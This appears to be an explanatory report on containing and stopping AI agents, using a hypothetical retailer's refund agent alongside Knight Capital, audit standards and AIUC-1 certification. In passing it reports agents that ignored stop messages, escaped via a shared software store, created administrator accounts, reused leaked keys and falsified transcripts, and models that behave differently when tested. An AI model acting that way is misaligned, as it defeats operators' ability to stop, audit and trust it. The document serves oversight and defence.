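Summer Yue's agent kept running despite her messages but stopped when she ended every process on the computer. This worked because the agent was running on a single machine. A company's agent may run as dozens of copies in the cloud, where the software that manages them commonly restarts any copy that ends unexpectedly, on the assumption that it crashed. Someone who ended the refund agent's process might see a new one start seconds later, and would have to instruct the managing software to run no copies.

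Revoking the agent's access works even if nobody can find its process, so it usually makes sense to do that first. Staff still need to end the process afterwards, in case the agent has a credential nobody knows about. They should save the logs before ending it, since they will need them to work out what happened.

Stephen T (2026), who has worked in fraud detection and financial crime for two decades, sent the Financial Stability Board a personal response to its draft. He argues that a firm hasn't deactivated an agent if the agent's tokens still work. He wants firms to set a time limit for fully deactivating an agent once they decide to, including its credentials, sessions, tools and sub-agents, and to test regularly whether they can meet it. The limit starts at the decision, so a firm could meet it and still take days to notice that anything was wrong.

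The retailer could shorten the 60 minutes in several ways. If tokens lasted five minutes, the stop time would fall to 16 minutes, but the agent would have to renew its token 12 times as often and would stop working during any long outage of the system that issues tokens. Alternatively, the payment company could ask that system before each refund whether the retailer had revoked the token. Stephen T recommends such a check at or near the moment an agent acts, and says firms can store the answer briefly to save time. If the payment company reused each answer for up to a minute, revocation would take about a minute, as the plan assumed. The simplest solution may be to let the person on duty reduce the agent's refund cap to zero, which would work whatever token the agent had.

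Stopping sub-agents and queued jobs takes separate steps. A sub-agent with its own token can keep working after someone revokes the parent agent's token, unless the system that issues tokens records how they are linked and cancels them together. If the payment company sends some refunds in an overnight batch, refunds already in the batch will go out even if every token has been revoked by then. Staff therefore need a list of the places where the agent's work can be queued.

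### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows in unusual detail how a firm struggled to stop a fast automated system with valid access.

Knight's order router took large "parent" orders and sent them to the market as smaller "child" orders. Knight changed the router's code before the New York Stock Exchange launched a programme for small investors. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server had originally counted the shares it bought or sold, so that it would stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. Knight had moved this counting feature and never retested the code.

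When the market opened, orders for the new programme activated the old code. The router sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 because, as CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains, it couldn't detect when it had filled an order.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, giving the firm a chance to detect the fault before it lost any money. But Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013) lists the ignored error messages among the regulator's charges.

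Once trading began, Knight's technicians tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly. This activated the old code on those servers too, and the router sent more unwanted orders. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand the fault.

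The final loss works out at about $10 million for every minute the router ran. Even after the router stopped, Knight held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions, which it had to close at a loss. The incident almost bankrupted the company, according to Finance Magnates (2013), and by December it had agreed to a takeover by a rival.

### What trading rules require, and where the comparison fails

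The American market access rule mainly aims to block bad orders before they reach the market. Besides the credit and capital thresholds, it requires brokers to have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders (Mondaq). Brokers must also review whether their controls work, and the SEC (2013) found that Knight had not done this adequately.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, are more explicit about stopping an algorithm. Like the American rule, they require firms to apply limits before an order goes out, including limits on its price, value and volume and on the number of messages the firm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the firm's system must disable the algorithm until a designated person switches it back on.

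The EU rules also cover each part of stop time. The firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Compliance staff must always be able to use the "kill functionality" themselves or directly contact someone who can. The kill functionality must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from.

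The retailer could copy most of these rules for refunds, because each refund has an amount and all of them go through one payment company that can refuse them. The rules would be much less useful for the agent's other tools. Orders on an exchange follow a standard format, and a firm can cancel them until they execute, but an agent may act through email, databases and websites, each with a different way of cancelling an action or none.

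A trading algorithm also doesn't try another way into the market when an exchange rejects its orders, whereas OpenAI's agents created new administrator accounts and used keys that earlier agents had left behind. Knight could sell its unwanted shares, even at a loss, but a company can't retrieve customer records that an agent has emailed to a stranger.

Trading firms can also concentrate their staff in market hours. The refund agent runs all night, so an alert sent within five seconds is of limited use if the person who receives it is asleep.

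### Can people keep up with agents?

If the refund agent made 200 refunds a minute and a person needed 20 seconds to judge each one, the retailer would need 67 people reviewing refunds at once. The Financial Stability Board's draft acknowledges that this is impractical. It also lists misconceptions that weaken oversight, including the belief that involving a person is enough to make it effective. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, the draft describes a "human-in-command" approach, in which people decide how much freedom an agent has and set its limits rather than approve every decision.

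Attackers can also exploit human reviewers. Stephen T warns that attackers could send many harmless requests through an agent until reviewers got used to approving them, then add a harmful one. More reviewers wouldn't necessarily solve this, since they would get used to approving requests too.

The Financial Stability Board suggests using AI to help monitor AI, with automated alerts that people act on. In some cases, AI may have to do most of the monitoring, although people remain accountable. The Asian Banker reports that some supervisors in IOSCO are also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

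However, the agent and its monitor may make the same mistakes. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays one claim in 100, and a second model that checks its decisions misses one error in 20. If their mistakes are independent, one claim in 2,000 leads to a wrong payment that the monitor misses. If the monitor misjudges every claim that the agent does, the figure is one in 100, the same as with no monitor.

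Stephen T thinks that an agent and its monitor could fail together if they use the same or similar models, and that both may miss a new type of fraud if they were trained on similar data. He gives no measurements, but this is plausible because a monitor has to read the customer's messages to judge a claim, so text written to manipulate the agent also reaches the monitor. Using a model from a different supplier should help, though suppliers train their models on much of the same public text.

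He therefore also wants firms to use hard limits and to protect the limits' settings against unnoticed changes. A program that adds up refunds can't be persuaded to ignore some of them, but it also can't distinguish false claims from genuine ones, so the retailer has reason to use both the program and an AI monitor. If the retailer lets the monitor stop the refund agent, it should list the monitor in its inventory, because an attacker who controlled the monitor could shut down refunds.

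### When stopping does harm

The Frontier Enterprise opinion piece *Do AI agents in banking need a kill switch?* suggests that banks ask whether they can turn an agent off "without taking down something we need". For the refund agent, the answer depends on staffing. If the agent normally makes three refunds a minute and a clerk needs four minutes for each, replacing it takes 12 clerks. If only five clerks know how to do the job, the backlog would grow by 105 refunds an hour.

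An abrupt stop can also leave work half finished. If the agent is stopped after paying a refund but before marking the order as refunded, a clerk may pay the customer again. Before anyone restarts the agent or takes over its work, staff should compare the payments with the orders.

The retailer can reduce both problems by stopping only part of what the agent does. It could withdraw the refund tool but let the agent keep answering questions and collecting details, so that clerks need less time for each claim. If the fault concerns large refunds, the retailer could require approval for anything above £50. The retailer needs to prepare and test these partial stops in advance, because an engineer who improvises one during an emergency may make things worse, as Knight's technicians did. Partial stops are unsuitable when the cause is unknown. If an attacker might be controlling the agent, the retailer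 should cut off all its access and accept the backlog.

Staff can stop an agent more readily when the service can keep running without it. The Asian Banker describes a large bank where an agent proposes fraud-detection rules, and analysts review the rules before they take effect. If the bank switched the agent off, the approved rules would presumably keep working, and the bank would only lack new ones until it fixed the problem. If the agent instead decided which payments to block, switching it off would force the bank to choose between letting fraud through and holding up honest customers' payments.

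A service that can't tolerate an interruption needs a fallback ready before the agent starts work. For important uses of AI from outside suppliers, the Financial Stability Board suggests planning to switch to another supplier or continue the service manually. A manual fallback weakens over time, because clerks who haven't processed a refund for two years will be slow and make mistakes. A second agent running on the same model is a poor fallback if the model caused the fault.

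Stopping many agents at once could harm people other than their owners. Stephen T suggests that if agents moved criminal money very quickly through several banks, the banks' automated defences might freeze assets and cut connections at the same time, leaving parts of the financial system temporarily short of cash or unable to settle payments. He offers this as a possibility for the Financial Stability Board to monitor and cites no case of it happening.

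### How prepared are organisations to stop an agent?

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) reports an April survey of 230 US banking professionals, most of them senior. Respondents chose the area of AI incident response in which their institution was least prepared. Kill-switch protocols for models came second at 34.35%, behind reporting AI failures to regulators at 37.83%. The other two options, compensating customers and preparing for attacks, made up the remaining 28%.

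American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* adds the top two answers together and presents the total as the share of banks that lack these controls. The survey can't support that headline because it counted people rather than banks, and each person had to choose one weakest area from four. A respondent might have chosen the kill switch even if their bank had a good one, because its other areas were better, or chosen regulatory reporting even if the bank had no kill switch. The question also covered AI models in general, including fraud detectors and credit scores as well as agents.

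About 79 of the 230 respondents considered stopping a model their institution's weakest area, which is worrying for such a basic control. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared. In a separate question about human factors, 34.21% chose automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system's output, as the greatest risk to AI safety. At a bank with this problem, staff may not be inclined to use a kill switch even if it works.

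Measured stop times are harder to find than opinions about readiness. The best public figures come from incidents, such as Knight's 45 minutes and the one to 18 days, depending on what counts as stopping, that it took to stop OpenAI's agents. Companies have little reason to publish drill results, especially bad ones, so a retailer that measures 71 minutes can't easily tell whether that is typical. Stephen T noted that none of the case studies in the Financial Stability Board's draft showed a firm stopping a misbehaving agent, and asked for one covering every step from detection to the review afterwards.

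## What documents show that containment works, and who checks them?

Joan Hartley can tell the retailer's board that the refund agent has a £50,000 cap and that staff can stop it in 71 minutes. But the directors would have only her word for it, and her department wants to keep the agent. To check this, they need containment evidence, meaning records showing that an agent's limits and the means of stopping it exist and work.

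Suppose the retailer has by now repaired several weaknesses. The payment company applies the cap to any 24-hour period, the customer database gives the agent no more than 500 records in any hour, and the reporting agent can read the database but not change it. Every morning, the finance department compares the previous day's refunds with returned goods and couriers' delivery records. (These repairs are invented, like everything else in the retailer's file.)

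### What belongs in the file

| Document | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory extract, 16 November | The agent's owner, tools and credentials, as recorded on that date | That the entries are right, or that no other agents exist |
| Permission settings | What the payment company and the database are set to allow | That they enforce their settings |
| Tests of forbidden actions | The systems refused a £501 refund, a payment over the cap and a command to delete a table | That no other route exists |
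| Stop drill | Staff needed 71 minutes to stop test refunds | How long they would need at 2 a.m. on a Sunday |
| Action log | What the agent did, and when | Why it did it, or what it did in systems that keep no log |
| Change records | Who changed the model, prompt, tools or permissions, and who approved it | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Incident reports | Faults that staff noticed, and their response | Faults that nobody noticed |
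| Accepted exceptions | Which weaknesses the retailer is living with, who agreed to that and until when | That this person understood the possible loss |

A document is stronger evidence if it comes from the system that enforces the limit. The engineer who built the agent could supply a screenshot of the agent's spending cap, but it might show the wrong account or an outdated setting. Internal audit can avoid these errors by asking the payment company for the settings directly.

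Testers also have to send the forbidden request directly to the tool that would carry it out. If the agent declines a £501 refund in a chat, that shows only how the model responded to one message. To test a £500 limit, a tester has to send the £501 request straight to the refund tool and see whether the tool rejects it. She should then repeat the request in a test copy with the limit switched off, to confirm that the limit was what stopped the refund.

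The list of exceptions is easy to neglect. The finance director has accepted the hour-long delay the drill revealed, but only until 31 January, when the payment company will start checking tokens before each refund. The end date matters because people stop noticing a weakness they have lived with for a year. It also matters that the finance director signed instead of Hartley, who would have been accepting a risk her own agent creates for the rest of the company.

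### Who keeps the log?

In 1995, the British bank Barings collapsed after one of its traders, Nick Leeson, concealed losses of about £827 million. An opinion article in Observer about controls on AI agents attributes the concealment to his running both the bank's trading in Singapore and the back office that recorded and settled his trades. Anyone in London who wanted to check on him relied on that office's records. An internal audit had identified this weakness a year earlier, but managers didn't deal with it promptly.

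The article's author, who advises companies on AI, concludes that no agent should control or be able to alter the only authoritative record of its actions. Even without Leeson's motives, an agent could spoil a record by deleting a log while clearing disk space, or by recording a refund as failed because the confirmation never arrived. METR also found falsified passages in some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion.

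The retailer can have the refund tool, rather than the agent, write the log, and can store the log under an account the agent can't use. It can also add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who later alters an entry then breaks the sequence from that point on, unless they can also recalculate every later code. The codes reveal changes to old entries but not actions that were never logged.

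For those, the retailer needs a second record. The payment company keeps its own list of refunds, which nobody at the retailer can edit. If the retailer's log has 310 refunds for Tuesday and the payment company's list has 312, someone has to explain the difference. The same rule should apply to people, so neither Hartley nor the engineer should be able to edit the log.

### Good design and proof of operation

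Auditors ask whether a control would work if people followed it, and whether it did work over a period. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a technology company's controls over its information systems against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, as the insurance software company Percipience (2026) explained when it announced its own. A Type II report also covers how the controls operated over a period, often six months or a year.

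An auditor can judge the design of finance's morning comparison by reading the procedure and working through one example. To judge whether staff carry it out, she picks days at random and asks for the signed comparison from each. If staff skip the comparison on 5% of days, a sample of 25 days has about a 28% chance of including none of the skipped ones. A sample of 60 reduces that chance to about 5%.

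Auditors often test an automatic control once and then check the change records, because software that nobody has altered should work as it did before. This is reasonable for the payment company's cap but doesn't work for the model, which can respond differently to the same message.

Limits that seldom take effect need deliberate testing. The retailer's customers have never claimed more than £45,000 in a day, so the agent has never reached its cap. A year of clean records would look the same whether the cap worked or someone had switched it off partway through.

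### A safety case on one page

A board member given eight documents still has to work out whether together they show that containment works. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which states a claim about a system, gives an argument for it and supports each step of the argument with evidence. Operators of British offshore oil and gas installations have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, following the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

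The refund agent's safety case could look like this:

| Part | Refund agent, 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Before staff stop it, the agent can't pay out more than £100,000 or read more than 1,000 customer records. It can't delete the customer database. |
| Argument about money | The payment company pays at most £50,000 in any 24 hours. An alert or the morning comparison reveals a fault, and staff stop the agent, within 48 hours. It can therefore reach the cap at most twice. |
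| Evidence | Cap setting from the payment company; refused test payment; two weeks of signed comparisons; stop drill |
| Argument about records | The database releases at most 500 records in any hour. An alert goes out when the agent opens a second customer's record in one chat, and staff stop it within 71 minutes. It can therefore reach the limit at most twice. |
| Evidence | Database setting; refused request for a 501st record; test of the alert; stop drill |
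| Argument about deletion | Neither the refund agent nor any agent it can email has a credential that can delete records. |
| Evidence | Reach graph; permission settings; refused test command |
| Assumptions | The agent can't obtain another agent's token. The payment company changes the cap only with the finance director's written consent. Finance makes its comparison at weekends too, and it catches any large run of false refunds. Someone with authority to stop the agent is always on duty. |
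| If the cap fails | The agent could empty the payment account, which holds up to £3 million. |
| Not covered | Misuse of leaked addresses; losses caused by the nine other agents on the same account |
| Exception | Tokens work for up to an hour after staff disable the agent's account. Accepted by the finance director until 31 January. |
| Void if | The model, prompt, tools or permissions change; anyone raises a limit; another agent starts acting on the refund agent's emails; a drill takes longer than 71 minutes |
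| Prepared by; checked by | Joan Hartley; internal audit |

The £100,000 is twice what Hartley would have given the board. In her £50,000 estimate, she didn't allow for a fraudster who avoids setting off the alert until finance makes its comparison the next morning. Two weeks of records show that finance has started making this comparison, but they aren't enough to show that it will continue through Christmas.

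Flaws are easier to find in an explicit argument. An internal auditor might notice that the agent could open one record belonging to the wrong customer in every chat but never a second, so the alert would never go out. Nobody would know to stop the agent, and the claim about 1,000 records would be false. The retailer could fix this by having the database check each request against the customer's login.

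A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved in the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Hartley has a similar reason to judge the refund agent generously, so the auditor's job is to try to disprove the claim.

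### When the evidence expires

Each document in the file describes the agent on a particular date, and how long it stays useful depends on what it describes. If the retailer changes the refund agent's model or prompt, its old tests of how the agent responds to hostile messages are out of date, because the agent may now respond differently. But the test showing that the payment company refuses to exceed £50,000 remains valid until that company changes its own software or settings, because the limit doesn't depend on the agent's model or prompt.

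New tools and permissions invalidate more of the file. A tool for issuing vouchers, for example, would let the agent hand out money that the cap doesn't cover, so the claim itself would be wrong, not just the evidence for it. The retailer would have to redraw the reach graph and write a new argument.

A model supplier may update a model without changing its name, and the update won't appear in the retailer's change records. If the supplier offers a fixed version, the retailer can ask for it. Otherwise, the retailer can rerun its tests on a schedule. For its own changes, the retailer can set up its release software to block a new version of the agent until someone has rerun the affected tests.

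Evidence can also become outdated when an agent's use changes, even if the agent stays the same. EthicAI, a British company that sells independent AI assurance, told the Financial Stability Board in its response to the June draft that an organisation may certify an agent for one purpose and gradually use it for others, making the certificate "a potentially stale label". It recommends comparing the certified scope with actual use over time. If store managers started using the refund agent to settle disputes with suppliers, for example, its safety case would no longer describe what it does.

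### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a tester sends the refund agent 300 hostile messages and none of them gets a false refund. If each message independently had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time. The test therefore can't rule out a success rate just under 1%, and at that success rate a fraudster who sent 1,000 messages would almost certainly get at least one false refund. Real fraudsters may do better, because they can change their approach after each failure.

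The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Researchers have found that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. A test also covers only the escape routes that somebody thought of. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out through a shared software store that the company's engineers had treated as safe.

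A failed test is much more informative than a passed one, since one false refund proves that false refunds are possible. These problems also affect tests of hard limits less than tests of behaviour. The payment company counts the money the same way whether or not the model recognises a test, though the tester needs to check the settings on the live account as well as the test account. The retailer should therefore base its claim on limits wherever it can, and use tests of the agent's behaviour to estimate how often those limits will be needed.

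### Who checks the file?

| Checker | What they can examine | Who pays | What they can do if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Any system or record in the company | The company | Report to the board |
| External auditor | Controls within an agreed scope | The company under audit | Criticise the controls in the report |
| AIUC-1 auditor and tester | The agent that the company submits | The company seeking the certificate | Withhold the certificate |
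| Insurer | Whatever it asks for before offering cover | The policyholder, through premiums | Raise the price, exclude the risk or refuse cover |
| Buyer | Whatever the contract entitles it to see | The buyer, directly or through the price | Suspend the agent or change supplier |
| Financial supervisor | Almost anything relevant to its duties | Usually the firms it supervises, through fees | Order changes or impose a fine |

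Internal auditors have the best access because they can watch a drill, read the code and question the engineer. But they can't make managers act, as the ignored warning at Barings showed, so they need to be able to report directly to the board. They may also have no one who understands agents well enough to notice a path missing from the reach graph.

External auditors are more independent, but they look only at what the engagement covers. A supplier's SOC 2 report might cover its data centres thoroughly and never mention its agents. Guidelines for auditing AI applications from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, therefore start by having the reviewer obtain such reports and check whether AI-specific risks were in scope. In October, the AICPA opened a consultation on changes to the SOC 2 criteria, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

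Auditors can also assess AI against frameworks such as NIST's guidance on AI risk or the international standard ISO 42001, but the Journal of Accountancy reports that auditors have to supplement these themselves or with help from software developers. According to EthicAI, ISO 42001 certifies how an organisation manages AI and doesn't test whether people's oversight of a particular model works. A company could hold the certificate without knowing whether its refund cap was switched on. EthicAI sells assessments that go further, so its criticism is partly an advertisement, but it describes the standard fairly.

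### The AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to fill this gap by certifying individual agents. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, which SOC 2 leaves out.

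The American audit firm Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February. Schellman says AIUC's staff first help a company fix gaps in its controls, then test the agent against hostile scenarios, looking for invented answers, prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. An auditor then examines the evidence, which according to the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) includes production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC issues the certificate.

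AIUC-1 certification takes roughly four to ten weeks, and the certificate lasts 12 months if AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which supplies AI customer service agents. Quarterly testing is an improvement on an annual audit, but a supplier could change its model the day after a test and sell the new version for almost three months before the next one.

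Most of the companies that have announced certificates sell software or services to other businesses. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help accountants with audits, announced its certificate in May. BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG says its American firm was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have a certified AI capability. Sensiba's first assessment was of Cresta, another customer service platform, and AIUC observed it to decide whether Sensiba was competent to audit.

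A certificate for a supplier's product can't cover what a customer connects it to. If the retailer had bought its refund agent from a certified supplier, the certificate would not have protected it from the reporting agent's administrator credential, which the retailer's own engineer had set up. AIUC's test categories also don't include the largest loss an agent could cause, because that depends on the buyer's account balance and caps.

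Zeltser, a security executive, has more basic concerns. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the supplier decides what to submit, including which tools and data flows. The supplier also chooses its auditor, and auditors want repeat business. AIUC accredits the auditors, whereas outside bodies accredit auditors for ISO 42001. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

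AIUC's founders reply that a lax certificate would cost them money, because they would have to pay claims on the agents they had certified. That is a better safeguard than the rating agencies had, but AIUC would have less reason to be strict if it passed most of the risk to other companies. The reply also doesn't address the fact that AIUC helps companies repair their controls and then tests them. Accountants call this a self-review threat, since people tend to be easy on their own work. Schellman says it only assesses and gives no advice, so at least the final audit avoids this problem.

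Professional bodies have nevertheless begun to support the AIUC-1 standard. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to its public registry in June, but this isn't an independent endorsement because the Alliance helped develop the standard. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA joined AIUC in October in offering a certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 reviews.

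Zeltser advises buyers to treat a certificate as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. They should ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and request the results of the latest quarterly test. If the supplier can't name the model version, the certificate may cover a product it no longer sells.

### Insurers, buyers and supervisors

An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it has a stronger reason than most checkers to look closely. Observer's article gives the example of cyber insurers, which made multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) a condition of cover, so companies adopted it to stay insured. A company that misstates its controls can lose its cover. In 2022, the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the customer, International Control Services, had wrongly stated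 that it used multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. If the retailer told its insurer that the £50,000 cap was always on, the retailer would need records to prove it.

Insurers can also decline to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026, so a company's policy might not cover its agent. Even a policy that does cover the agent has a limit, and the insurer has little financial reason to care about harm above it.

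Insurers also have little data on past losses from agents. Banks dealt with a similar shortage by pooling anonymous records of their failures through an association called ORX, which has collected more than one million events since 2002. An article in Observer calls for companies that use AI to do the same, starting with an agreed definition of an incident.

Large buyers can demand evidence through their contracts. The same article proposes that they agree on minimum terms, including independent test results relevant to the intended use, access to evidence after an incident, and the right to suspend an agent while the supplier fixes a fault. A large bank could probably get these terms, but a small retailer would have to accept the supplier's standard contract. A group called PACT AI, whose members include the National Retail Federation and Mount Sinai Health System, began organising buyers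 around independent verification in the summer of 2026. The group is too new to show whether its members will hold suppliers to any requirements.

The retailer's most valuable contract may be the one with its payment company, because most of the retailer's argument about financial harm depends on a cap that the payment company runs. The contract could require the payment company to give notice before any change to the cap, let the retailer test it, and provide a copy of the refund list after an incident.

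Supervisors can demand evidence without a contract. *Agent Risk Management*, an essay by a practitioner, reduces their examinations to four questions: what standard the firm set, how it tested the system against that standard, whether the system met the thresholds, and whether an informed outsider would find the approach reasonable. A bank that sets a low standard can easily answer the first three, so the result depends heavily on how hard the examiner presses the fourth.

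### The scientists' call for a standard

Containment would be easier to check if all these checkers agreed on what counts as adequate. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the scientists consider the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient and want the registry to become public eventually.

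The letter asks organisations that develop, deploy or test such systems to adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that in the short term this includes airgapping, or disconnecting a system from the internet. The signatories warn that future incidents will otherwise do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

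Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to humanity's existence. The two sides partly agree about the incidents, since the letter also blames "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If ordinary engineering failed, that is a reason for someone outside the company to check it.

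The proposed standard would suit a laboratory better than a business that runs agents for its customers. OpenAI could have run its hacking exercises on computers with no route to the internet, but a refund agent can't pay refunds without a connection to the payment company. It isn't clear that the letter covers such an agent, though its underlying model may well be able to write an attack. For agents that have to stay connected, a standard would need to specify which limits an outside system must enforce, how often someone must test them and who may see the results.
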